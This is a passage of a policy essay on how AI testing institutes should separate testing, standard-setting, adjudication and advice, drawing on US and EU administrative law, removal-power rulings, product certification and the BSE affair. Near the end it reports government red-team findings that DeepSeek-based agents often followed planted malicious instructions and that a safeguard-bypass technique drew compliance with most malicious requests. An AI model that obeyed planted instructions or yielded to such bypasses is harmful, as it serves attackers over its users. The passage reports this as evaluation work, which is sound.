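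In *Withrow*, the Court recognised that the risk of bias is sometimes too high, such as when the decision-maker has money at stake or has been the target of personal abuse from the accused. Two years earlier, in *Gibson v. Berryhill*, the Court had stopped a board of independent optometrists in Alabama from judging optometrists who worked for a chain, because the board's members stood to gain the chain's customers. An AI institute that borrowed staff from one developer to judge another's model would be more vulnerable under *Gibson* than under *Withrow*. Designing a test and then judging the result would probably not alone disqualify anyone.

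### A stricter approach in France

European judges have given more weight to appearances. In *Dubus S.A. v. France* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered a French banking commission that had opened a case against an investment firm, overseen the investigation and then reprimanded the firm. The court found a violation of the right to an impartial tribunal because the firm could reasonably believe that the same people had prosecuted and judged it. The court did not find that any member was biased.

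France's Constitutional Council applied similar reasoning to the telecoms regulator in 2013, after the regulator fined a cable company, Numericable. The official in charge of the regulator's investigations worked under the authority of its president, who also sat on the board that imposed penalties. The Council struck down the regulator's power to punish, and the government restored it in 2014 only after dividing the board into members who dealt with investigations and members who dealt with penalties. The French rule thus separates these functions even among the heads of the agency, whom section 554(d) exempts.

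The AI Office follows neither model closely. Its parent, the European Commission, has investigated and fined companies under competition law for decades. European judges have accepted that arrangement largely because a court can re-examine the fine in full. The AI Act provides the same safeguard by letting the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model's provider. A developer would therefore get an independent judge only after the Commission had decided, and its model could be off the market for a long time while it waited.

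### When a test result becomes a decision

In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the US Supreme Court considered a body that investigates and publishes without deciding anything. Louisiana voting registrars accused of discriminating against Black voters objected to the procedures of the US Commission on Civil Rights, which would not name their accusers or let them cross-examine witnesses. The Court upheld the procedures because the commission could not punish anyone or change anyone's legal rights, and existed to find facts that others might later use. An AI institute that publishes test results would closely resemble the commission. Harm to a developer's reputation would add little to a due process claim, because the Court held in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that a man whom police had named on a flyer of "active shoplifters" could not base such a claim on harm to his reputation alone.

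The doctrine applies even less to voluntary standards and advice, because a standard applies to everyone rather than deciding a particular case, and a recommendation leaves the choice to a minister.

Suppose that Congress requires a licence to sell any model with strong hacking skills. CAISSI does the testing, and a new licensing office makes the decisions after a formal hearing. A developer applies to release a model, CAISSI reports that the safeguards failed, and the office refuses. The APA treats granting or refusing a licence as adjudication. But this is an initial licence, so the exception applies, and CAISSI's testers could advise the licensing office in private. The protections in section 554(d) would therefore not cover the decision to block a first release, which is probably the most consequential decision that such a law would create.

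The full rule would apply, however, if the centre retested a model already on sale and the office moved to revoke its licence. Testers who had investigated the model could give evidence and face cross-examination, but they could not help to write the decision. The APA also requires the agency to give the licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it begins revocation proceedings, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires otherwise. The agency would presumably invoke the safety exception for a model that could break into hospital computer systems.

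All of this assumes that Congress requires a hearing on the record. If it left out the words "on the record", as it often does, the licensing decisions would be informal and the developer would have to rely on the Constitution, under which *Withrow* makes bias hard to prove. A legislature that wants separation in AI licensing would therefore have to write it into the licensing law, for first releases as well as revocations.

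A formally advisory report can also have the force of a decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the US Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency on how to operate reservoirs in Oregon and California without endangering two species of fish. The other agency could disregard the advice, but its staff might then face penalties if the fish came to harm. The Supreme Court held that ranchers and irrigation districts could challenge the advice in court because it had legal consequences of its own. The case was about access to the courts, and the justices didn't consider separation of functions. But it suggests that if officials could depart from an AI institute's findings only at serious legal risk, the institute would be making much of the decision, even if its reports were formally advisory.

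A further limitation, which better drafting would not remove, is that the doctrine protects the company in the case. If an evaluator is too lenient, perhaps because it wants access to the developer's next model, the developer has no reason to complain and the people at risk are not parties to the hearing. The combinations that most worry critics of AI institutes, such as testing against the institute's own standard or shading results to suit a minister, could all favour the developer. The 1941 committee's account of how people become attached to one side is relevant to these combinations, but the remedies Congress based on it mostly protect companies from being treated too harshly.

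### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Section 554(d)'s exemption for agency heads has mattered more since June 2026, because they now have less protection from removal by the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. A 1914 law allowed him to do so only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

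Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Roosevelt could not fire another FTC commissioner at will. The Court reasoned that the commission mostly assisted Congress, by investigating and reporting, and the courts, by helping with antitrust cases.

The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people exercising it on his behalf. He identified three executive powers in the modern FTC: making rules with the force of law, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing companies in federal court. In his view, an agency that carries out a law "against private parties" is exercising executive power even when its work resembles a court's or a legislature's.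 Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook* it ruled, five to four, that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. The president can remove a governor only for cause, and he had not given Cook the notice and hearing that the law requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) attributes the exception to the majority's view of the Federal Reserve as a successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely free of presidential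 control. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) instead puts the Federal Reserve in a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. An AI evaluator might fit into such a class, but it would be hard to find a comparable institution from the 1790s to serve as a precedent.

The rulings change nothing for CAISI today, because it has no statute and so no director protected from dismissal. They do affect what kind of body Congress could create next, because a fixed term and protection from dismissal used to be the standard American way to keep an expert body independent of the White House.

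### Is testing an executive power?

The best argument that it is not comes from the ruling itself. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and acknowledged that Congress can create offices that have none. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tests models by agreement and publishes the results makes no rules and gives no orders. Before *Slaughter*, in a December 2025 decision about two other agencies, the federal appeals court in Washington had suggested that some protection from firing might survive for such bodies. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's remark that the old precedent perhaps covered only agencies with "purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights, which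 the Louisiana registrars had challenged.

*Buckley*, however, was describing work done to help Congress. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, but not that it may "foist those agencies upon the President". CAISSI works mainly for the executive branch, and H.R. 9363 would tie it more closely to the president by letting its director advise the White House directly. It is hard to describe advising the president as assisting Congress, so combining advice with testing would weaken the case for a protected director.

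The Mint Board, the nearest thing to a founding-era testing body, doesn't help the case for independence either. Under a law of 1792, senior officials including the Chief Justice attended a yearly test of the Mint's gold and silver coins, and had to tell the president if the coins fell too far below the legal standard. The dissent in *Slaughter* cited the board as an early example of partial independence. The majority answered that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss, and that he could have removed even the Chief Justice from the board, though not from the bench.

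A lower court has since ruled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which mainly investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and makes recommendations. Trump had dismissed Alvin Brown from the board. On 31 October 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich held that the board's members exercise executive power and that Congress could not protect them from dismissal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The ruling makes it harder to argue that Congress could give an AI evaluator this protection. But unlike a voluntary testing institute, the board can also compel witnesses to testify and hears appeals from pilots who have lost their certificates.

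The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and issues recommendations, would come closer, though it too can demand evidence. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 33 multi-member executive bodies with at least one full-time member whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. By law, the president's power to remove members is limited at 16 of them, including the Chemical Safety Board. A ruling on that board would be a much better guide to what Congress can do for AI testing.

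Even if the Constitution permits protection from removal, Congress would have to grant it explicitly. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) concerned a board that analyses counterterrorism policy and advises the president and Congress. The board's statute did not mention removal. In an early order, the judges held that its members probably had no protection, because courts infer protection from a silent statute only for bodies that decide cases. Deciding no cases may help an advisory body escape *Slaughter*, but it also means that courts will not infer protection for its members.

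Congress could instead put the evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside its own auditors, but that route is also uncertain. Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, advises Congress from within the Library of Congress and is fighting her dismissal by Trump. SCOTUSblog reports that two appeals judges saw the dismissal as interference with an official who advises Congress, while a third thought she exercised executive power. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that the Court let her stay in office for now but left open whether the president can remove officials at the Library.

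On balance, a body that tests only by consent and reports to Congress as well as the executive has a reasonable claim to protected leadership, though it would be unwise to count on it after the transport ruling. The claim would weaken with each power that Congress added. Binding standards have the force of law, and licensing and fines act directly on private companies, so a protected director would almost certainly be unconstitutional if the same body had any of these powers. This gives American legislators a reason to keep testing apart from regulation, separate from any concerns about self-review or the fairness of hearings.

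Rules that separate functions within an agency are more legally secure. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural laws such as the APA, so Congress could still bar the people who test a model from taking part in decisions about it. It is less clear how well those people could resist pressure from their superiors. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers, and Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. Other precedents still protect ordinary federal staff, including, for now, the scientists who run CAISI's tests.

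## When the tester also writes the standard

Most legal rules on separating functions protect a company from officials who have already built a case against it. A body that tests models against its own standard may have no case against the company, but it can still reach the wrong answer because the people who check the result also made the choices behind it. American courts would probably not object to this arrangement. The rules for product testers are stricter, though they don't restrict quite what one might expect.

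### How the verdict can move

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model is dangerously good at breaking into company networks. Its staff choose the tasks and the success rate at which they will call the model dangerous. They also decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. Then they run the test and report whether the model reached that rate.

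In this invented example, the threshold is a success rate of 50%. The institute sets 40 break-in tasks and gives the model five attempts at each. The model succeeds in 96 of the 200 attempts, or 48%, and the institute reports that the model did not cross the threshold.

Chance alone makes this verdict uncertain. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 200), or about 41% to 55%, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once will often fail it again.

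Now suppose the staff have second thoughts after seeing the result. Any one of these changes would reverse the verdict:

| Change after the result | New comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% against 50% | Not crossed |
| Lower the threshold to 45% | 48% against 45% | Crossed |
| Give the model better tools and test it again | 108 of 200, or 54%, against 50% | Crossed |
| Discard four tasks as faulty, all of which the model failed every time | 96 of 180, or 53%, against 50% | Crossed |
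| Compare the top of the interval with the threshold | 55% against 50% | Crossed |

Each change is defensible. Real attackers would use better tools, some tasks do turn out to be faulty, and a cautious institute would rather treat a doubtful model as dangerous. But the staff could just as easily move the verdict the other way. Starting from 54%, they might decide that the better tools were unrealistic and report 48%. An institute that wants early access to the developer's next model has a reason to prefer the lower number. This can happen without any dishonesty if the staff look harder for faults in a result they didn't expect.

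Repeating the test without changing anything can also reverse the verdict. If the model's true success rate is 48%, a fresh set of 200 attempts will reach the 50% threshold about 31% of the time. An institute that ran three fresh sets and reported the highest score would find that the model had reached the threshold about two times in three.

More attempts would reduce the uncertainty due to chance. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 2,400 attempts and cost roughly $400,000. This assumes $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the UK institute's December test. But more attempts would not settle whether the tools were fair or where the threshold should have been set.

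These choices matter most when a result falls near the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for its success rate, so moving the threshold from 50% to 60% would not have changed the verdict. Critics of that result would have to dispute the choice of network instead.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Medical researchers register a trial before it begins so that they can't change what counts as success once the data are in. An AI institute could do the same with a written protocol that sets out the threshold, the tasks, the grounds for discarding a task, the tools and time the model gets, the number of runs, and whether the institute will compare the threshold with the score or with one end of the interval. In the example, the institute would then have to report 48% as "not crossed". It could still try better tools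 and report 54%, but it would have to present that as a separate finding and state the extra effort. It would probably need to lodge the protocol with an outside body instead of publishing all of it, because developers could train their models on published tasks.

A protocol doesn't ensure that the threshold is sensible. An institute that tested the developer's last model can guess roughly how the next will score and set the threshold with that guess in mind, before seeing any new results. A fixed level of testing effort also becomes outdated quickly, and a low score, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in the December test, may only mean that the testers stopped too soon.

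*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests that enforcing a threshold may require cautious, upper-bound estimates of risk. Many current methods give something closer to a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A score above the threshold is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a score below it is of safety. A protocol could allow for this by treating a model as over the threshold unless the whole interval lies below it. Under that rule, 96 successes in 200 attempts would count as crossing the threshold, and the model would need 86 or fewer to stay under it.

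Jackson and colleagues add that thresholds registered in advance probably need simpler, more repeatable methods than exploratory work does. An institute might therefore have to leave its most inventive tests out of the official verdict. Someone else could also set the threshold, on the principle that whoever writes a rule should not apply it, but the testers would still choose the tasks and how much effort to put into them.

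### How product testing handles the conflict

In product safety systems, standards organisations write the standards, and separate laboratories, inspectors and certifiers check products against them. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that private bodies do much of the checking in the EU, and that a single non-profit public authority in each country accredits and monitors them. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body.

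The bodies that do the checking have their own international standards. ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, 17020 covers inspection bodies, 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories, and 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. All four require impartiality, but they differ in how independent of the manufacturer a body must be. Accreditation bodies must be independent of both the bodies they assess and those bodies' clients, according to *ISO 17011*, a page by the American accreditation body Cyber AB. A manufacturer, however, can run its own accredited laboratory under 17025 if the laboratory controls the risks to its impartiality.

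Certifiers face a firmer rule. European Accreditation's *EA-2/20 Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020) says that developing a product for a manufacturer goes beyond consultancy, and that ISO/IEC 17065 and 17020 both forbid it. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, gives the reason in guidance on ISO/IEC 17021, a related standard for certifiers of management systems. It describes the risk when a certifier also acts as a consultant as "own interest, self-assessment".

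This rule applies to public bodies too. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 impartiality cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021) quotes the standard as also applying to "that part of government identified as the certification body". The wording covers the certifying office, not the whole government, which is similar to the American approach of separating staff within an agency.

These rules are meant to keep testers from judging products they helped make. None of them stops a tester from helping to write a standard.

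The EU AI Act separates these roles in the same way for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or biometric identification. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 28* page, notifying authorities, the national bodies that approve and monitor testers, may not do the testers' work themselves or sell consultancy. The officials who assess a testing body may not also decide whether to approve it.

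The European Commission's *Article 31* page sets out the rules for the approved testers, known as notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of any other business with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. But the same article requires notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards.

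EU legislators wanted testers to contribute to standards. This is probably safe because a committee writes each European standard, and manufacturers, national delegations and many other testers have a say in it, so no tester sets the threshold alone. An institute that writes its own standard lacks this protection, and consulting only the developers, as H.R. 9363 would require of the American centre, would provide little of it.

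Under the Act, companies assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses it lists, including education and employment, as Jacobs and colleagues note. In one unusual case, the Act combines enforcement and testing. When an outside body must assess a biometric system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, has to act as the notified body.

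Under the rules that product testers follow, today's AI institutes' work on standards might be less of a concern than two other activities. The first is helping a developer repair its safeguards and then testing the repaired version. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought it obvious that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and later audit it. The second is approving private evaluators while also evaluating models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the American centre would certify private auditors. If it also continued to test models, it would be doing roughly what Article 28 forbids notifying authorities to do.

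### The AI Office's joined role

Articles 28 and 31 don't cover general-purpose models, for which the European Commission combines the roles. The amended text of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats all references to the office as references to the Commission. The Commission can test a model and fine its provider, and it also asks Europe's standards organisations to write the standards.

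The Commission can write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is likely within a reasonable time. Providers that follow these specifications are presumed to comply with the law, while others must show that their own approach is at least equivalent.

The Act limits this power. The Commission must consult an advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states, and it must repeal the specifications once a formal standard covers the same requirements. These checks apply to writing the rules. They would work well if the specifications contained a definite threshold, because the Commission would then have set it before testing anyone.

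The current code of practice calls for providers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk but doesn't define the phrase. Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. The AI Office therefore has to decide what the phrase means while it is judging a particular company.

### NIST's cryptographic module programme

NIST, the agency that hosts the American centre, already runs a scheme that separates testing from the other tasks. With the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, it checks the cryptographic modules in products that the two governments buy. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a router, phone or disk drive. NIST writes the standard, currently FIPS 140-3, and accredits the laboratories that do the testing. David Hawes, who manages the programme, described it as "we've got a standard, we've got testing,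 we validate it" in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

NIST's *Modules In Process* sets out the steps for validating a module. A manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module against requirements derived from the standard. The laboratory then sends its evidence to the programme with a signed letter recommending validation. Government reviewers study the evidence and send back comments, which may lead to more testing. When both sides have settled the comments and completed a final review, the programme issues a certificate.

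This doesn't remove self-review entirely, because NIST still judges results against its own standard. But NIST doesn't produce the evidence, and people outside the agency have to be able to follow the standard. If a laboratory reported 96 successes in 200 attempts against a published threshold of 50%, NIST could question the work, but it could hardly move the threshold without the laboratory and the manufacturer noticing. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, though, which creates a different conflict of interest.

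The scheme has been slow. According to CyberScoop, NIST's last 30 validations as of early 2026 had taken an average of 348 days, although the agency had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. It did this partly by temporarily lowering its requirements. In 2024 the programme issued interim certificates that required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of five, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by the testing laboratory atsec.

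The wait has since shortened for most new modules. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November 2026 contains 182 modules, 12 of which were waiting for a review to start. Eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had waited 11 months or more.

Much of the delay has come from the review, the step that NIST kept for itself. A tracking page, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, shows that an Intel module spent at least 341 days on NIST's list in 2025 and 2026, including 250 days waiting for a reviewer. A review can also be slow after a quick start. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST's list showed that the reviewers were still working through comments.

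NIST acknowledges the problem in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), which says the review has "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and with faster software releases. The paper describes a project to automate parts of the review, and the agency hopes eventually to finish validations in days. But the NIST laboratory responsible for the programme lost about 89 employees in a year and now has 289.

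An AI version would have to be far faster, because a review lasting 348 days might well end after the developer had replaced the model. Standards are also easier to write for encryption than for AI. An encryption module has to do specified things, and a laboratory can check that it does them. Testers of a frontier model look for abilities that nobody specified, and what they find depends partly on how hard they look.

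### The case for joining

The best reason for letting AI testers write standards is that a laboratory can't follow a method nobody has managed to write down. Existing tests are also some way from measuring real danger. According to Jackson and colleagues, most evaluations take place in controlled, simplified conditions, and their results don't translate easily into estimates of harm in the real world, where attackers and defenders keep adapting. Somebody has to improve the methods before a separate body can standardise them.

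The people who run the tests are best placed to write the standard. After the setup error in the UK institute's December test, anyone who writes a standard for such tests will know to specify the attacker's starting access and to check it before the first run. Fort (2024) argues more generally, in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, that running evaluations gives institutes scientific insights useful for standards. A separate body could learn the same lessons from reports, but it would learn them later and probably miss some of the detail.

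Relying on standards committees might also be too slow. The main international committee for AI standards, run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), works on proposals from its members. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner, and AI has been moving much faster than that. In April 2026, the UK institute's easier network was the limit of what models could do. A standard based on that limit would have been out of date within seven months.

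Araujo and colleagues report that some critics object that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. The overlap was fairly small in 2024, when Fort found that standards bodies had mostly worked on terminology and general AI standards and were only starting on risk management.

These arguments are strong for test methods but much weaker for thresholds. Fort suggests that a group of like-minded governments, working through their institutes, could best agree on safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk. That is a good reason for similar countries to work together, but it doesn't show that the testers should set the thresholds. An engineer who has run a test a hundred times is the best judge of whether a task is faulty, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. The argument about speed doesn't help much here either,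 since a minister or a small committee can change a threshold in an afternoon.

### When the case expires

The case for having one body both test models and write the testing methods ends when outsiders can follow a written method and get the same result. An institute can check this by, for example, having two teams each give the same model 200 attempts under the same instructions. If the model's true success rate is near 50%, chance alone will rarely separate their results by more than about ten percentage points. A larger gap suggests that the method leaves too much to the tester's judgment, and the testers who wrote it should keep refining it as they test. If teams that had no part in writing the method keep getting matching results across several models, a standards committee can take it over, with the institute as one contributor among many.

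Frontier testing doesn't seem to have reached that point, since an outside team couldn't repeat the UK institute's hardest test without access to its network. Some fields will reach it sooner than others. Cybersecurity has established ways of describing attacks, but Jackson and colleagues note that there are no past cases to learn from when modelling how people might lose control of an AI system. It would make sense to hand over methods one field at a time, probably with cybersecurity among the first.

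Legal penalties may arrive before the testing methods are ready, as has already happened in the EU. If testers could no longer write the methods, the standards would be left to people who know less about what goes wrong in a test. But if the AI Office also decides what counts as acceptable after seeing a company's results, the company can't know in advance what it has to meet, and the public can't tell whether the office was lenient. Even before the methods improve, the office could avoid much of this by having someone else set the threshold and by filing its protocol before each test.

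## When the adviser also tests or writes standards

Filing a protocol before a test stops the testers from moving the threshold after they see the score. It protects much less against a minister who wants a particular answer, because a minister can influence which tests the institute plans and whether anyone outside government sees the results. This pressure is hardest to resist when the same people test a model and advise the government on what to do about it.

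### How policy and findings mix

If a government has promised not to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, officials who support that promise can influence an evaluation without falsifying a number. They can have the institute spend its limited time testing whether models solve mathematics problems instead of whether they help with biological weapons. They can describe a success rate of 48% as "below the danger threshold" when "close to the danger threshold" would be just as true. They can also hold the report back until Parliament has voted. A careful reader may notice slanted wording but can't examine tests the institute didn't run or reports it hasn't published.

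Technical staff can also make the opposite mistake and present a policy choice as a finding. If a model fails 104 of 200 break-in attempts and the institute tells the minister that it is "safe to release", somebody has decided how much danger the public should accept. The minister receives that decision as if it were a measurement, and may welcome it because an unpopular choice is easier to defend by pointing to the experts. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this a "science charade" in a 1995 article on toxic chemicals. She argued that agencies present policy choices as science partly because judges are reluctant to second-guess science. The Supreme Court had encouraged this reluctance in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which told courts to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

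### The Red Book

American regulators argued about this problem in the early 1980s. Several agencies were restricting chemicals that might cause cancer, and industry groups complained that officials were distorting the science to fit rules they had already chosen. One proposed remedy was a central panel of scientists outside the regulatory agencies. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

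It divided risk assessment into four steps. For an industrial solvent, assessors first ask whether it can cause cancer, then how the risk rises with the dose, then how much of the solvent people take in. Finally, they combine the answers into an estimate of harm. Risk management begins after that, when officials weigh the estimate against costs, the law and the alternatives.

The committee listed about 50 points at which assessors have to make choices that the evidence doesn't settle. One is whether to use body weight or surface area to convert a dose that harms mice into a dose for people. For a 30-gram mouse and a 70-kilogram person, scaling by surface area implies that people are about 13 times as sensitive per kilogram as mice (the cube root of 70 ÷ 0.03). An agency could therefore make a chemical look about 13 times as dangerous by choosing one respectable method over the other.

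The committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in written guidelines before looking at a particular chemical. It also urged them to distinguish conceptually between assessing a risk and managing it, so that readers could tell scientific findings from economic and political considerations. But it advised against putting the two jobs in separate institutions, because assessors might study questions that no regulator needed answered, regulators might misread estimates from people they rarely met, and decisions would take longer. The committee preferred to have agencies publish their assessments and send them to independent scientists for review before making decisions.

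### BSE and its two remedies

Three years later, British government vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for supporting farmers and the food industry and, with the health department, for protecting consumers. In the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted what its scientists could tell others about the disease, partly because it feared the news would hurt exports.

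Ministers appointed a small group of scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to advise them on BSE. In 1989 the group judged the risk to people "remote", but warned that if it was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers and officials repeated the reassurance for years and usually left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in people. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

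The official inquiry under the judge Nicholas Phillips, which reported in October 2000, concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers over consumers, though people often say it sided with farmers. The inquiry also found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. It blamed officials' fear of public panic, which led them to reassure people when they should have explained what was still unknown.

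The science policy researchers Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone are less forgiving. They point to Southwood's later admission that his group had thought about urging a ban on cattle brain in food but considered it a "no-goer" with the ministry. If so, the scientists fitted their advice to what they thought the ministry would accept, before any minister saw it and without being told to. An inquiry that looks for evidence of pressure could easily miss this.

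Britain and the EU drew different lessons. The British government moved food safety out of the agriculture ministry into a new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, before Phillips reported. The agency answers to Parliament through health ministers and has a legal power to publish its advice to them. The reform separated food safety from the promotion of farming but left science and policy together, because the agency both assesses and manages risks.

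The EU separates the job of assessing food risks from the job of deciding what to do about them. Regulation 178/2002 created the European Food Safety Authority, which gives scientific opinions on the risks. The European Commission, usually with the member states, decides what to allow, and may consider other legitimate factors such as public concern or the feasibility of controls. The authority can study a danger without waiting for a request and must publish its opinions, including those of dissenting experts. If another EU scientific body disagrees with it on a point of substance, the two must resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it. The Commission can reject an opinion, but the public can see when it does because the opinions are published.

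AI institutes are closer to the old British arrangement than to either reform. Most are inside ministries with an interest in the industry's growth, and few have a legal right to publish.

### Value judgements inside the assessment

The main objection to the European approach is that assessment can't be kept free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is a moral question.

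The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 how early these judgements enter. In the 1970s researchers fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, to rats and examined slides of their livers. Other pathologists later looked at the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a dangerous chemical than about banning a harmless one might count a doubtful growth as a tumour. The risk managers then receive a tumour count, and that choice is hard to see in it.

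AI evaluators face similar choices. In the invented test with 200 attempts, an institute that ignored chance would clear a model with up to 99 successes, while a cautious one would clear a model with up to 86. The institute can't determine by experiment which rule to use, because the choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

The distinction between assessment and policy is still useful. The choice between 99 and 86 is small enough for a minister to make and publish before the test, and engineers can then apply it. But a separate assessment body will still make policy in small ways, so its reports won't be the "pure science" some people want. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) asked agencies to involve risk managers before an assessment starts, so that it addresses the decisions they face. This makes assessments more useful, but it also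 gives managers more opportunity to influence them.

### Tests of Chinese models

The American centre has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to study them, including for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points. A policy goal therefore determined what the centre tested. An elected government can legitimately direct testing in this way, provided that readers of the evaluations know it did.

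The largest study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

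The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The testers were much more cautious. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates*, they said that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that their measurements had known limitations. With that warning about foreign AI, Lutnick was advising buyers as well as summarising the results.

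Some of the official wording also made differences sound larger. NIST said in its summary that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives the underlying rates, which were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. A company using the model in English might reasonably care more about the 5% rate. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, the centre built the censorship test itself because no standard one existed.

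Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, dismissed the study as a political "hit piece" meant to protect American companies. He objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats DeepSeek's models as spying tools, but it does not refute the hijacking results, which a company that wants to build an agent needs to know about.

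The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is better evidence of how it works. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On the five mathematics and science benchmarks that the centre used, V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four and trailed it by one percentage point on the other. On the rest it did worse:

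| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |
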